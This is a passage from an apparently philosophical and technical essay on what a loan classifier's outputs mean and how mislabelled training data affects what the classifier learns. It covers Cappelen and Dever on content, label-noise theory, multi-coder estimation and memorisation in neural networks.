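However, a person's interests may change within hours, while the dial on an altimeter is public and stays the same from one reading to the next. Knowledge maximisation is therefore more plausible if only the aims built into an established use of the system count, such as a lending policy that staff follow and applicants can challenge. A bank could still change what its scores are about by changing the policy, but it would be harder to do so retroactively to escape a complaint. The drawback of this restriction is that a newly trained classifier may not have an established use yet.

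### A cancer detector that drifts

Kripke's theory has a known difficulty with names whose reference changes over time. In Gareth Evans's example, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Europeans mistook it for the name of the island, and it now refers to the island, even though the chain of uses leads back to the mainland.

Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that drifts similarly. To fill in the details, suppose a hospital trains the system on scans that doctors have labelled for cancer, then keeps adjusting it every month. After some years, its high scores track inflamed tissue more closely than tumours, and doctors have started using them to decide whom to treat for inflammation. The original training anchored the system to cancer, and if that training still determines the content, the system has become a bad cancer detector, whereas if present use determines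 it, the system is now a good inflammation detector.

Cappelen and Dever think some questions of this kind have no predetermined answers. The system's training and use so far don't determine what its output expresses, and people will settle it by how they go on to use the system. What the output expresses is therefore indeterminate, not just underdetermined, though later events can remove the indeterminacy.

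This is reasonable to say about "Madagascar", since little depended on exactly when the name changed its reference. It is harder to accept for a patient whom the system flagged during the change. She has inflamed tissue and no tumour, and wants to know whether her result was wrong. Perhaps there was no answer on the day of the test, and later usage can't provide one. Or perhaps later usage determines what her result meant, so its truth depended on decisions that nobody had yet made. Either way, the hospital can still say that she has no tumour and that the score led her doctors to suspect one. Pat's cases could raise the same two possibilities if the bank has only just begun to use the network.

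### Contents that nobody has a word for

All the candidates so far have English descriptions. In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever ask whether an output might have a content that people lack altogether, which they call alien content. They imagine a community where lifespans are falling and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data into a data-mining system. It identifies a crucial factor, which it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. There may be no existing word for what these have in common.

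A loan classifier's high scores might likewise pick out a group of applicants that doesn't match "high risk", "moves often", or any other phrase Pat could have written down. Cappelen and Dever say that the builders of a credit system want its outputs to mean "high risk" or "low risk" because they want it to answer their own question. But wanting the outputs to have these meanings doesn't guarantee that they do.

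Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with alien contents. One is to look for a bridge, a familiar content close enough to the alien one to be useful. The other is to add a new word for the alien content, such as "gloobish", to our own language. They warn that this second way is harder than it sounds. Suppose people define "gloobish" as having whatever feature the system detects whenever its red light comes on. Anyone can then use the word at once, but they learn almost nothing about the feature. We want our deference to the system to make "gloobish" mean the feature itself. That might require the system to be something that can know things, or that we can respect as an expert, and it may be neither.

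Interpreter-centred knowledge maximisation also has trouble accommodating alien content. If the right interpretation is the one that gives readers the most knowledge, the theory will tend to favour contents they can already grasp, as it favoured "high risk" over the disjunctive property in Pat's first case. It could select an alien content only if people could somehow learn from that content, for instance by successfully deferring to the system. In the later paper, Cappelen and Dever describe the move from the speaker's knowledge to the reader's as one way to adapt the theory. Another, they say, would be to find a more general state of tracking evidence, which takes the form of knowledge in people and some other form in AI systems.

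The philosopher Matti Eklund takes Cappelen and Dever's discussion as the starting point for his work on alien content. He separates this topic from the question of whether AI systems genuinely use language. We can assume that they do and ask how their meanings would relate to ours.

### What counts as content

If machines can have contents that we lack, they might also get their contents in ways that we don't. Cappelen and Dever see that this could be used to defend almost any claim about content. In their example, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings from the positions of their quartz crystals. To rule this out, Cappelen and Dever compare content with a recession. A recession is a kind of economic slowdown, so a society without banks or money could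 have one if its bartering slowed down, but not because everyone in it needed a haircut. Similarly, a theory of how a machine gets its contents has to produce something that functions as content.

Mścisławski complains that Cappelen and Dever never explain in their 2021 book what they mean by "content". Their 2024 paper, which appeared online in January 2022 and doesn't mention his review, contains at least part of an answer. They say that content, among other things, lets us assess actions, and the steps from one state to another, as rational or not. For systems that don't act or reason as people do, they suggest looking at how well the systems do what their designers built them for. A loan classifier would then have whatever contents make best sense of judging it as a guide to lending. That favours "high risk" in both of Pat's cases, but only because it again relies on the bank's purposes.

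Mścisławski also objects that the book moves from one theory to another without enough justification. It uses Kripke for "high risk", a theory of mental files for names, and a theory based on function for the act of applying a predicate to someone. He adds that when a theory runs into trouble, Cappelen and Dever don't make clear whether it has failed or only needs more work. Their later paper partly defends the variety by arguing that how words get their meanings is contingent, and that names, logical connectives and moral terms may all get theirs differently. If so, a book about AI could reasonably need several theories. But someone who wants to know what Pat's labels anchored the output to still needs a reason to use one theory for "high risk" and not another.

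## What labelling errors do to the best possible classifier

Mistaken labels can make a classifier's scores unreliable by changing the function it learns. Having too few files or a badly chosen network can also make them unreliable. To isolate the effect of the labelling errors, suppose that the bank has unlimited labelled files and that training finds the function with the lowest possible expected loss. Suppose too that the hand-coders have notes from an interview with each applicant, and that the classifier never receives these notes.

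### The function that unlimited data selects

Consider all the applicants whose files contain the same entries, x. They can still differ in how risky they are, because the form leaves things out, such as a guarantee that one of them has given for a brother's debts. Let q(x) be the share of them who are high risk, and let p(x) be the share whom the coders mark "high risk". If the classifier gives all these files the output s, its average squared loss on them is

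p(x)(1 − s)² + (1 − p(x))s²

which is smallest when s equals p(x). So if the coders mark 30% of these files "high risk", the best output is 0.3, even if all the applicants are safe borrowers.

With unlimited data, the output always tracks the probability that the coders would mark such a file "high risk". If the coders never make mistakes, p(x) and q(x) are equal, and the output also tracks the probability that such a file is high risk. If they do make mistakes, how much p(x) and q(x) differ depends on the kind of mistakes.

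### Errors at a fixed rate

Let a be the rate at which the coders mark low-risk applicants "high risk", and b the rate at which they mark high-risk applicants "low risk". In the simplest case, a and b are equal, and every file has the same chance of getting a wrong label. Diochnos (2026) calls this random classification noise in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey of the theory. If a and b differ but still don't depend on what is in the file, the noise is class-conditional.

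The files marked "high risk" come from two groups. High-risk applicants make up a share q(x) of those with file x, and the coders mark 1 − b of them. Low-risk applicants make up the other 1 − q(x), and the coders mark a of them by mistake. Adding the two gives

p(x) = (1 − b)q(x) + a(1 − q(x)) = a + (1 − a − b)q(x)

*Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (Gish, Silovsky and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula and uses it to correct a classifier's cut-off. If a + b is less than 1, p(x) rises in a straight line from a to 1 − b as q(x) goes from 0 to 1, so riskier applicants still get higher scores.

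If a = b = 0.2, then p = 0.2 + 0.6q. When q is 0.5, p is 0.5 too, so the bank rejects the same applicants as it would with perfect labels, although one label in five is wrong.

The effect is different when coders tend to give people the benefit of the doubt. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.4, p = 0.05 + 0.55q, which exceeds 0.5 only when q exceeds 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Applicants with a 70% chance of being high risk now score 0.435 and get their loans. The classifier therefore labels a narrower group "high risk" than before, though nobody chose a stricter standard. A bank that knew both error rates could restore the original group by moving its cut-off to (1 − b + a)/2, here 0.325.

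Equal error rates are harmless only when the cut-off is 0.5, as Hand (2006) points out in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. Suppose lending to a high-risk applicant costs a bank four times as much as rejecting a low-risk one. The bank should then reject anyone whose chance of being high risk is above 0.2. But with a = b = 0.2, no noisy score is ever below 0.2, so a bank that kept this cut-off would reject everyone who wasn't certain to be low risk. The correct cut-off on the noisy scores is 0.32.

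These errors also affect how we should interpret the classifier's score. With the lenient coders, an applicant whose q is 0.6 scores 0.38. That is exactly the probability that the coders would mark her file, but it is much lower than the probability that she is high risk. While the error rates stay fixed, each probability is a function of the other, so the score tracks both. They are still different quantities, because training the coders would change the probability that they mark her file but not the probability that she is high risk. The formula doesn't determine which of the two the score expresses.

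It does show how little Pat's three mistakes would matter if they were accidents. Suppose 3,000 of the applicants in the training set are low risk, so that three wrong marks make a = 0.001. With unlimited files and this error rate, the cut-off would be q = 0.4995 instead of 0.5. Most people with the same entries as A would have the right label, so the best classifier wouldn't single A out. A real network given A's file only once may memorise it, but that error would come from the shortage of data as well as from the wrong label.

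Engineers can usually search only a limited family of functions, and random classification noise is fairly harmless in that case too. Diochnos gives Angluin and Laird's (1988) result that if each label is wrong with probability η, a classifier that is wrong about a share r of applicants will disagree with a share η + (1 − 2η)r of the labels. With η = 0.2, a classifier that is wrong about 10% of applicants disagrees with 26% of the labels and one that is wrong about 15% disagrees with 29%, so the better classifier still matches more of the labels.

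Labelling errors mainly increase the amount of data needed. Gish and colleagues show that any error in estimating p produces an error in q that is 1/(1 − a − b) times as large. At a = b = 0.49, that is a factor of 50. When a + b reaches 1, the line is flat, so every applicant has the same p and the labels contain no information about risk.

### Errors that depend on the file

Suppose that the form asks about investments, and that the coders mark every bitcoin speculator "high risk" but label everyone else perfectly. The error rates now depend on the input, and Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the general formula:

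p(x) = a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x))q(x)

For speculators, a(x) = 1 and b(x) = 0, so p(x) is 1 whatever their real risk. For everyone else, p(x) = q(x). The best classifier therefore gives every speculator the maximum score and predicts "high risk or speculator". More files labelled the same way would not change this. Moving the cut-off can't separate safe speculators from risky ones, because they all have the same score.

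With a milder prejudice, the bank ends up rejecting a group that no ordinary phrase describes. If the coders wrongly mark only 30% of the low-risk speculators as high-risk, then p = 0.3 + 0.7q for speculators. The bank therefore rejects speculators once their q passes about 0.29, but rejects everyone else only once q passes 0.5.

Dependence on the file isn't always this harmful. Suppose the coders get tired and mislabel 40% of the long files and 5% of the short ones, with equal rates in both directions. Every applicant is still on the correct side of 0.5. But the ranking changes: a long file with a q of 0.9 scores 0.58, and a short file with a q of only 0.6 scores 0.59. Cannings and colleagues prove that the verdict on a file stays correct if a(x) + b(x) is less than 1 and

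(b(x) − a(x)) / [(2q(x) − 1)(1 − a(x) − b(x))] < 1

The condition limits how much the two error rates can differ, and the limit is strictest for borderline files, where q(x) is close to 0.5. The tired coders meet the condition because their two rates are equal, but the coders who mark every speculator fail it because their two rates add up to 1.

Without the interview notes, a coder sees only what the classifier sees, so among applicants with identical files, the coder will mark the same share of high-risk applicants as of low-risk ones. This means that a(x) + b(x) = 1 for every file. The labels may still be a good guide to risk if the coder is a good judge of files, but they add no evidence about risk beyond that judgement. The hand-coder in *Making AI Intelligible* may well be in this position, and if so, the best classifier can only be as good a guide to risk as the coder's opinion of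 each file.

Theorists have positive results for many kinds of noise, but the speculators fall outside the main ones. Diochnos describes Massart noise, in which the error rate may vary from file to file but must stay below a fixed limit under one half, so the correct label for any given file is still the more common one. Even under Massart noise, the guarantees can be weaker than they look. A well-known algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues, for classifiers that compare a weighted sum of entries with a threshold, limits how often the result disagrees with the noisy labels rather than how often it is wrong about the target. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) notes that most methods avoid the difficulty by assuming that errors don't depend on the file once the true label is fixed.

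The shared-property reading favours "high risk or speculator" and the coder's-intention reading favours "high risk", a split similar to the one over A, B and C. Another candidate is "someone whom these coders would mark high risk", which applies to the same people as "high risk or speculator" as long as the coders' habits don't change. Even unlimited files labelled by the same coders can't distinguish this candidate from "high risk or speculator". Files labelled by different coders might, but their labels would be evidence about a different group's habits.

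### Two explanations of the same labels

So far we have treated the error rates as known. In practice the bank sees only the labels, and many combinations of error rates and real risks could have produced them. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data, however much data there was.

Suppose the bank's files fall into two sorts, and the coders mark 20% of the first sort and 60% of the second "high risk". The labels may be perfect, in which case 20% and 60% of these applicants really are high risk. Or the coders may wrongly mark 20% of the applicants who are not high risk (a = 0.2) and miss 40% of those who are (b = 0.4). In that case, nobody with the first sort of file is high risk and everybody with the second sort is. The bank could then tell from the file exactly who is high risk, whereas if the labels are perfect, the file leaves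 a good deal of doubt.

Intermediate explanations also work, with any a up to 0.2 and any b up to 0.4, because p(x) can't fall below a or rise above 1 − b. The choice of explanation can change who should get a loan. If a third sort of file has a p of 0.45, then on the first explanation these applicants have a 45% chance of being high risk and should get their loans. On the second, their chance is (0.45 − 0.2)/0.4, or 62.5%, and the bank should refuse them.

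The bank could resolve this underdetermination by thoroughly investigating a few hundred applicants and comparing the findings with the labels. But the error rates also depend on how the bank defines default. Hand notes that lenders commonly count customers as defaulting once they are three months behind with repayments, and that four months might be more useful if the economy changed. Suppose a fifth of the customers who fall three months behind catch up before the fourth month. A coder who consistently applies the four-month rule then has b = 0 under the four-month definition and b = 0.2 under the three-month one.

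An adversary can create the same kind of ambiguity on purpose. Diochnos presents a theorem by Kearns and Li about malicious noise, where an adversary can sometimes replace a whole example, both file and label. Suppose two rules disagree only about one sort of file, which 10% of applicants have. The adversary can replace one example in 11, and each time inserts a file of that sort with the wrong label. Honest files of that sort make up 10% of the remaining 10/11, which is also 1/11 of the total. Right and wrong labels for that sort of file are then equally common whichever rule is true, so no amount of data will show which one is.

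### Assuming as many errors as possible

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) shows which assumptions would pick out a single explanation. The first is that the total noise is below a limit, which here means that a + b is less than 1. Without this assumption, the labels would fit equally well with coders who had high and low risk reversed.

The second assumption is mutual irreducibility. The files that high-risk applicants submit form one population, and those of low-risk applicants form another. The two are mutually irreducible if neither population is a mixture that contains some proportion of the other. Blanchard and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to q(x) reaching both 0 and 1, or coming as close to them as we like. The populations may still overlap heavily. Two bell curves with the same spread and different centres qualify, because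 each becomes negligible compared with the other far enough out in one direction. If one curve is wider than the other, they don't qualify.

Together, the two assumptions leave exactly one explanation. The error rate a must equal the lowest p(x), and b must equal 1 minus the highest p(x), so in the loan example a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Under this explanation, the labels are noisiest and the two populations are furthest apart, which is why Blanchard and colleagues call it maximal denoising.

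The first assumption resembles Davidson's principle of charity because it means, roughly, that the coders are right more often than not. Full charity would require setting a = b = 0, so that the coders never make a mistake. Maximal denoising instead attributes as much error to the coders as the labels allow.

The argument for maximal denoising is that other policies behave badly. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a method must choose the mutually irreducible explanation if it meets four conditions. It must give an answer for every pair of distinct noisy populations, treat the two categories symmetrically, and never change its noise estimate greatly when the noise changes slightly. If it identifies two populations as clean, it must also recover the same two after a little noise is added to them. That last condition excludes the policy of always trusting the labels. These conditions are reasonable,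 but they aren't evidence about any particular coders. Even if the bank's labels were perfect, maximal denoising would treat applicants with a 60% chance of being high risk as certain to be high risk.

Whether the second assumption is true depends on the target. Hardly any form could show for certain that someone will default, since people recover from debt and careful people lose their jobs. More plausibly, some forms could show for certain that someone is high risk. So a bank has to decide which property the labels are about before it can judge the assumption, and it can't use maximal denoising to make that decision.

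The method can work well where the assumption is plausible. Blanchard and colleagues tested it on handwritten 3s and 8s, where some images are surely unmistakable. When 10% of the images under one label and 25% of those under the other were mislabelled, their main estimator gave 13% and 26%. An alternative that estimates the rates from the highest and lowest scores gave 11% and 6%, which suggests that extremes are hard to estimate from a limited sample. They also applied the method to pulses from radiation detectors, which they labelled as neutrons or gamma rays by time of flight. The main estimator gave error rates of 1% and 6%. Nobody knew the true rates, so they could only check that these estimates were consistent with the physics.

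### Several coders and an estimated truth

Another way to find the error rates is to have several people label the same files. The standard model comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). The model assumes that each file has one true category, that each coder has their own error rates, and that coders' errors are independent once the true category is fixed. If an applicant is low risk, for example, knowing that Pat marked her "high risk" doesn't help predict whether the next coder did.

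Independence allows us to multiply. If π is the share of applicants who are high risk, the chance that three coders all mark a file "high risk" is

π(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃) + (1 − π)a₁a₂a₃

Three coders can label a file in eight ways, and since the eight frequencies add up to 1, seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns, namely π and two error rates for each coder. Two coders give three free frequencies and five unknowns, and one coder gives one free frequency and three unknowns. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, explain that one or two coders are therefore generally not enough, but three are enough if each coder's labels carry some information. Two are enough if the files fall into two groups with different shares of high-risk applicants, which gives six free frequencies and six unknowns.

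*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A program starts with provisional error rates and uses them to calculate how likely each applicant is to be high risk. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Taking each coder's error rates into account can overturn a majority vote. Suppose half of the applicants are high risk. Two coders wrongly mark 40% of low-risk applicants "high risk", and a third does so for 5%. All three wrongly mark 10% of high-risk applicants "low risk". If the first two mark a file "high risk" and the third marks it "low risk", the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for a high-risk applicant and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152 for a low-risk one. The applicant is therefore probably low risk, even though most of the coders chose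 "high risk". In a simulation with three coders whose errors depended on the true category, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a score of 0.881 for the Dawid and Skene method and 0.794 for majority voting.

The Dawid and Skene model fails when the coders share a mistake. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 200 are high risk, 100 are low-risk speculators, and 700 are neither. Three coders believe that speculators are high risk. Each independently marks 90% of the high-risk applicants and 90% of the speculators "high risk", along with 10% of the rest. The model fits these labels perfectly with 300 "high-risk" applicants and error rates of 10%, so it treats the speculators as truly high risk.

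Of the 800 applicants who are actually low-risk, each coder wrongly marks 160 (20%) as high-risk. If those errors were independent, all three coders would wrongly mark the same applicant in about 6 cases. They do so in about 74, nearly all of them speculators. Because the model assumes that the coders share no prejudice, it treats their agreement as evidence that the speculators belong to the category. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) makes the same point about language models that check each other's answers: estimators of this kind fail precisely when the models share errors.

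Adding coders who share the same belief hardly reduces bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors average out, so the panel becomes more confident but stays almost as biased as a single member.

The theorems for error rates that depend on the file don't cover the speculators either. *InstanT* (2023) states that three "informative" labels per case are necessary and sufficient to identify such rates. With two categories, a label is informative only if a(x) + b(x) isn't 1. The three coders mark 90% of speculators whether or not they are high risk, so for speculators a(x) = 0.9 and b(x) = 0.1, and the labels carry no information about their risk.

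If only some coders share the prejudice, their disagreement with the others gives some evidence of it. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) models biases shared by groups of coders and recovers them fairly accurately from synthetic data. But this too needs an assumption about which group is right. The Dawid and Skene model can also treat a difference in definitions as a difference in accuracy. If only one coder in three counts late payers as high risk, the model may assign that coder a high error rate, even though all three applied their own definitions correctly. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) finds a similar tension between assuming a single truth and trying to learn how coders' answers are distributed.

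When every coder makes the same error, only something outside their labels can reveal it. Many projects check labels against a trusted "gold standard" set, but those labels often come from people too. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, uses items with five independent annotations each as its gold standard. This protects well against careless annotators, but much less against a belief that all five share. A bank can at least check repayment records, which don't depend on what its coders think of bitcoin, although defaulting isn't quite the same as having been high risk.

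## Whether neural networks learn the mislabelled cases

If the bank had unlimited data, Pat's mistakes on the files of A, B and C would make almost no difference to which classifier fit best. But a real bank has a few thousand files, and A's may be the only one of its kind. Whether the trained classifier follows "high risk" or "high risk or one of A, B and C" then depends on what kind of function the bank trains and how.

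### Three classifiers and the same three files

Suppose there are 4,000 files with 30 entries each. A logistic regression multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. To give A a high score, training would have to change weights that also apply to everyone who resembles A, and those people's labels counteract that change. A therefore keeps a low score despite Pat's label.

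This protection comes from having few weights, not from the simple form of the function. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that a classifier of the same simple form can fit all its wrong labels if the inputs have enough dimensions. For example, if the inputs included a separate column for each customer number, the weight on A's column would affect only A, and training could adjust it to fit A's label.

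A nearest-neighbour rule does the opposite. It gives each applicant the label of the most similar training file, so A gets "high risk", and so does any new applicant whose file is closer to A's than to any other. If each training file supplies the label for roughly the same share of new cases, the three wrong labels are applied to roughly one new case in 1,300. A rule that uses the most common label among the five nearest files would usually avoid repeating Pat's mistake.

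A large neural network may or may not learn the mislabelled cases. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned to give every training image its random label. It was right on 9.78% of new images, which is no better than guessing, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels with otherwise the same settings. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, another network fitted 95.2% of over a million random labels.

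Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n different inputs with d entries each. For the bank, that is 8,030 parameters, a very small network by current standards. An ordinary network therefore has more than enough parameters to fit Pat's three mistakes, but training won't necessarily make it fit them.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

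In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on image sets in which between 20% and 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise the exceptions.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with wrong labels on 20% of the training images. After five epochs, or passes through the training set, the network gave 96% of the mislabelled images their true category, although it had never seen their true labels. It had fitted half of the wrong labels by about epoch 18 and 98% by epoch 200. Meanwhile, its accuracy on new digits fell from a peak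 of 97.3% to 85.5%.

The order makes sense given how training adjusts the parameters. Under the usual loss for classification, a file's effect on the parameters grows with the gap between its score and its label. At first, thousands of correctly labelled files move the parameters in similar directions, and three wrong labels hardly matter. Later, the classifier fits the correct files well, so each has little effect. If the gaps on the 3,997 correct files average 0.0005, they add up to about 2, while three wrong labels with gaps of 0.95 add up to 2.85. The remaining training then goes largely into fitting A, B and C.

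Networks don't always fit the right labels before the wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113 and found that the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. The same happened on MNIST when each update used the whole training set instead of a small batch. A bank therefore can't assume that stopping training early has kept a network from learning Pat's mistakes.

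### Robust on new cases, wrong about A

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled MNIST digits for every correctly labelled one, so that only about 11 labels in 101 were right. A network designed for images still classified 91% of new digits correctly. The correct label was slightly more common than any one wrong label, which was sufficient given enough examples. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Gish and colleagues point out that this robustness comes from the errors being random, so any method that estimates the noisy labels accurately enough should share it.

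But Rolnick and colleagues measured accuracy on new digits. A classifier could do very well on that test and still give A the label that Pat gave. To find out whether it does, we need to know how it would have labelled A if A's file had been left out of training.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use this comparison to define memorisation. For A's file, the degree of memorisation is

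P(A is marked "high risk" after training with A's file) − P(A is marked "high risk" after training without it)

where the probabilities cover the random elements of training, such as the initial parameters. If 95% of the networks trained with A's file mark A "high risk" and 4% of those trained without it do, the degree is 0.91. Leaving out each image in a large collection in turn would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks on random subsets containing 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not.

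On ImageNet, about 32% of the images had a degree of memorisation of 0.3 or more. The most strongly memorised images were a mixture of mislabelled, ambiguous and unusual ones. Memorising the unusual ones was useful. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the images above 0.3, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number at random. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, they removed the memorised images that had most helped with particular test images, and accuracy on those test images fell from 72% to 45%.

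Their explanation is that many real categories contain rare kinds of case, and a training set may include only one example of each. If a bank's files include one beekeeper, and he is high risk because a single disease could destroy his income, a network needs to memorise his label to do well on the next beekeeper. During training, nothing distinguishes his file from A's, since each has a label that contradicts the pattern in the other files.

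Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, faced the same difficulty when they tried to remove wrong labels automatically. They trained several classifiers on part of the data and used them to check the rest. Discarding a file only when every classifier disagreed with its label kept more of the true exceptions but also more of the mistakes. Discarding it when most of them disagreed removed more of both. Under either rule, someone would still have to check their finances to tell the beekeeper from A.

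### Where a network keeps a wrong label

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that small language models can start working out the correct answer before they produce a memorised wrong one. They trained one model to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers wrong. It learned the wrong answers almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly. They then applied the model's final read-out step to its earlier layers to see which answer it would have given at each stage. On the sums with memorised wrong answers, the second layer gave the correct first digit about half of the time and the wrong one about 10% of the time. At the next layer, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

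Another of Du and colleagues' models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model has to identify the mentor to work out the correct answer, but not to repeat a memorised wrong one. Yet when they erased the information about the mentor from its internal state, the model also got worse at repeating memorised answers, though less so than at giving correct ones.

Fodor's theory requires the response to A to depend on the general response to risky borrowers, and not the reverse. A network that computes the ordinary answer and then alters it comes close to meeting this condition. But Liu and Lu found a network that seems not to meet it. They trained it to add numbers with 80% of its training labels wrong, and it did badly on new sums. Each neuron's weights formed a mixture of waves. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the network added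 new numbers almost perfectly. The discarded waves, run as a separate network, still reproduced many of the wrong labels and contributed little to correct addition. The memorised responses in that network could largely survive without the general one, so Fodor's condition would fail. Both results come from small networks on artificial tasks, and nobody has shown which arrangement a loan classifier would have.

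Researchers also disagree about how much wrong labels change a network's internal representations. Feldman and Zhang kept the earlier layers of one trained network fixed and retrained only the last layer on different subsets of the training data. They found 38 strongly memorised images, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They inferred that the earlier layers had already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for BERT, a language model, after training on film reviews with 10% of the labels wrong. Just before the output, BERT's representations of the mislabelled reviews were often more similar to those of reviews in their true category than to those in their assigned one. BERT had learned from a lot of other text before it saw these labels, which may be why they changed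 its representations less.

### What happens to the applicants near A

A wrong label that a classifier has memorised can change its predictions about other people. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, distinguishes the information about wrong labels that a classifier stores from the part that affects its predictions on new inputs. He trained five kinds of classifier on the same 4,096 examples, with 10% to 20% of the labels wrong, and all five fitted almost every label. On new inputs, the error rate of a nearest-neighbour rule was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the best possible classifier, while the error rate of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was only 0.5 points higher.

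Nikolaou built one of the five to show how small the effect can be. This classifier looks up the stored label for any input in the training set, and for every other input it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the one informative feature. Its error rate was only 0.1 points above that of the best possible classifier. It is the purest case of "high risk or one of A, B and C", because A's label changes the answer for A's exact file and has almost no influence on anyone else's.

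Ordinary networks fall in between. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, if a classifier fits even a few wrong labels, small changes to many inputs can cause it to misclassify them. A safe applicant might get a high score after a slight rise in income, because the new figure brings the file close enough to A's. The size of the affected region also depends on the method. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies a rule that averages all the training labels and gives nearer files more weight. Each wrong label dominates its neighbourhood if the weights fall too quickly with distance, but the errors can be much worse if they fall too slowly, because distant files then obscure the local pattern.

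Two networks that have memorised the same labels may also differ in which similar cases those labels affect. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had perfectly fitted the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on new images. If the bank retrained its classifier from a different starting point, A might get the same wrong score, but A's label might cause different applicants to be scored wrongly.

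### Training time, regularisation and size

Stopping training early would have kept Baygorrea and Gomes's network from learning most of the wrong labels. Engineers can also use regularisation, which adds constraints that discourage complicated functions. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was the best method they tried for hindering memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, stopped one of their networks from fitting random labels but did not stop others.

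Larger networks memorise more easily, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that this often doesn't make them worse on new cases. They trained networks to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, and added 1,400 pictures of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Small or shallow networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger and deeper networks did best after they had fitted every car, and stopping earlier brought no visible benefit. The result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars. They proved that this can happen in a simpler mathematical model, but left open how it happens in real networks.

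So a bank's large modern network will probably repeat Pat's label for A and treat most other applicants as if the label had been correct. But a network can get worse on some cases while its average accuracy stays good. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that networks trained without added label errors come to misclassify some test images that they had classified correctly for much of their training. This happened more in larger networks, even when their overall accuracy was the same.

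### An exception or a different property

If the network has memorised all three labels, then strictly speaking its outputs follow something like "high risk, or has a file in one of three small regions". Nobody intended the boundaries of those regions, and another training run would redraw them. The outputs no longer follow "high risk", because three low-risk people get high scores. They don't follow "high risk or one of A, B and C" either. As with the retired teacher, any stranger with the same entries as A would get A's score, and if A paid off a loan and applied again, the new file might get a low score.

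By this strict standard, though, no real classifier tracks being high risk, because all of them make mistakes about borderline applicants. So a usable notion of tracking has to allow some exceptions, and the leave-one-out test suggests a reason to count A among them. Deleting A's file would remove the high score for A and leave nearly everything else as it was, whereas deleting the file of one heavily indebted applicant would change almost nothing, because hundreds of similar files support the same response. The response to A is therefore a local addition to the general pattern, which doesn't depend on it.

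This reason is limited, because deleting the beekeeper's file would also remove only his own high score and those of a few people like him, yet his score is right. The test distinguishes isolated responses from shared ones, and a shared response can be wrong too. It supports the claim that the classifier tracks high risk with a local fault at A only if we already know that A is low risk. Otherwise, it supports the weaker claim that the response to A is not part of the general pattern.

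### Mistakes that form a pattern

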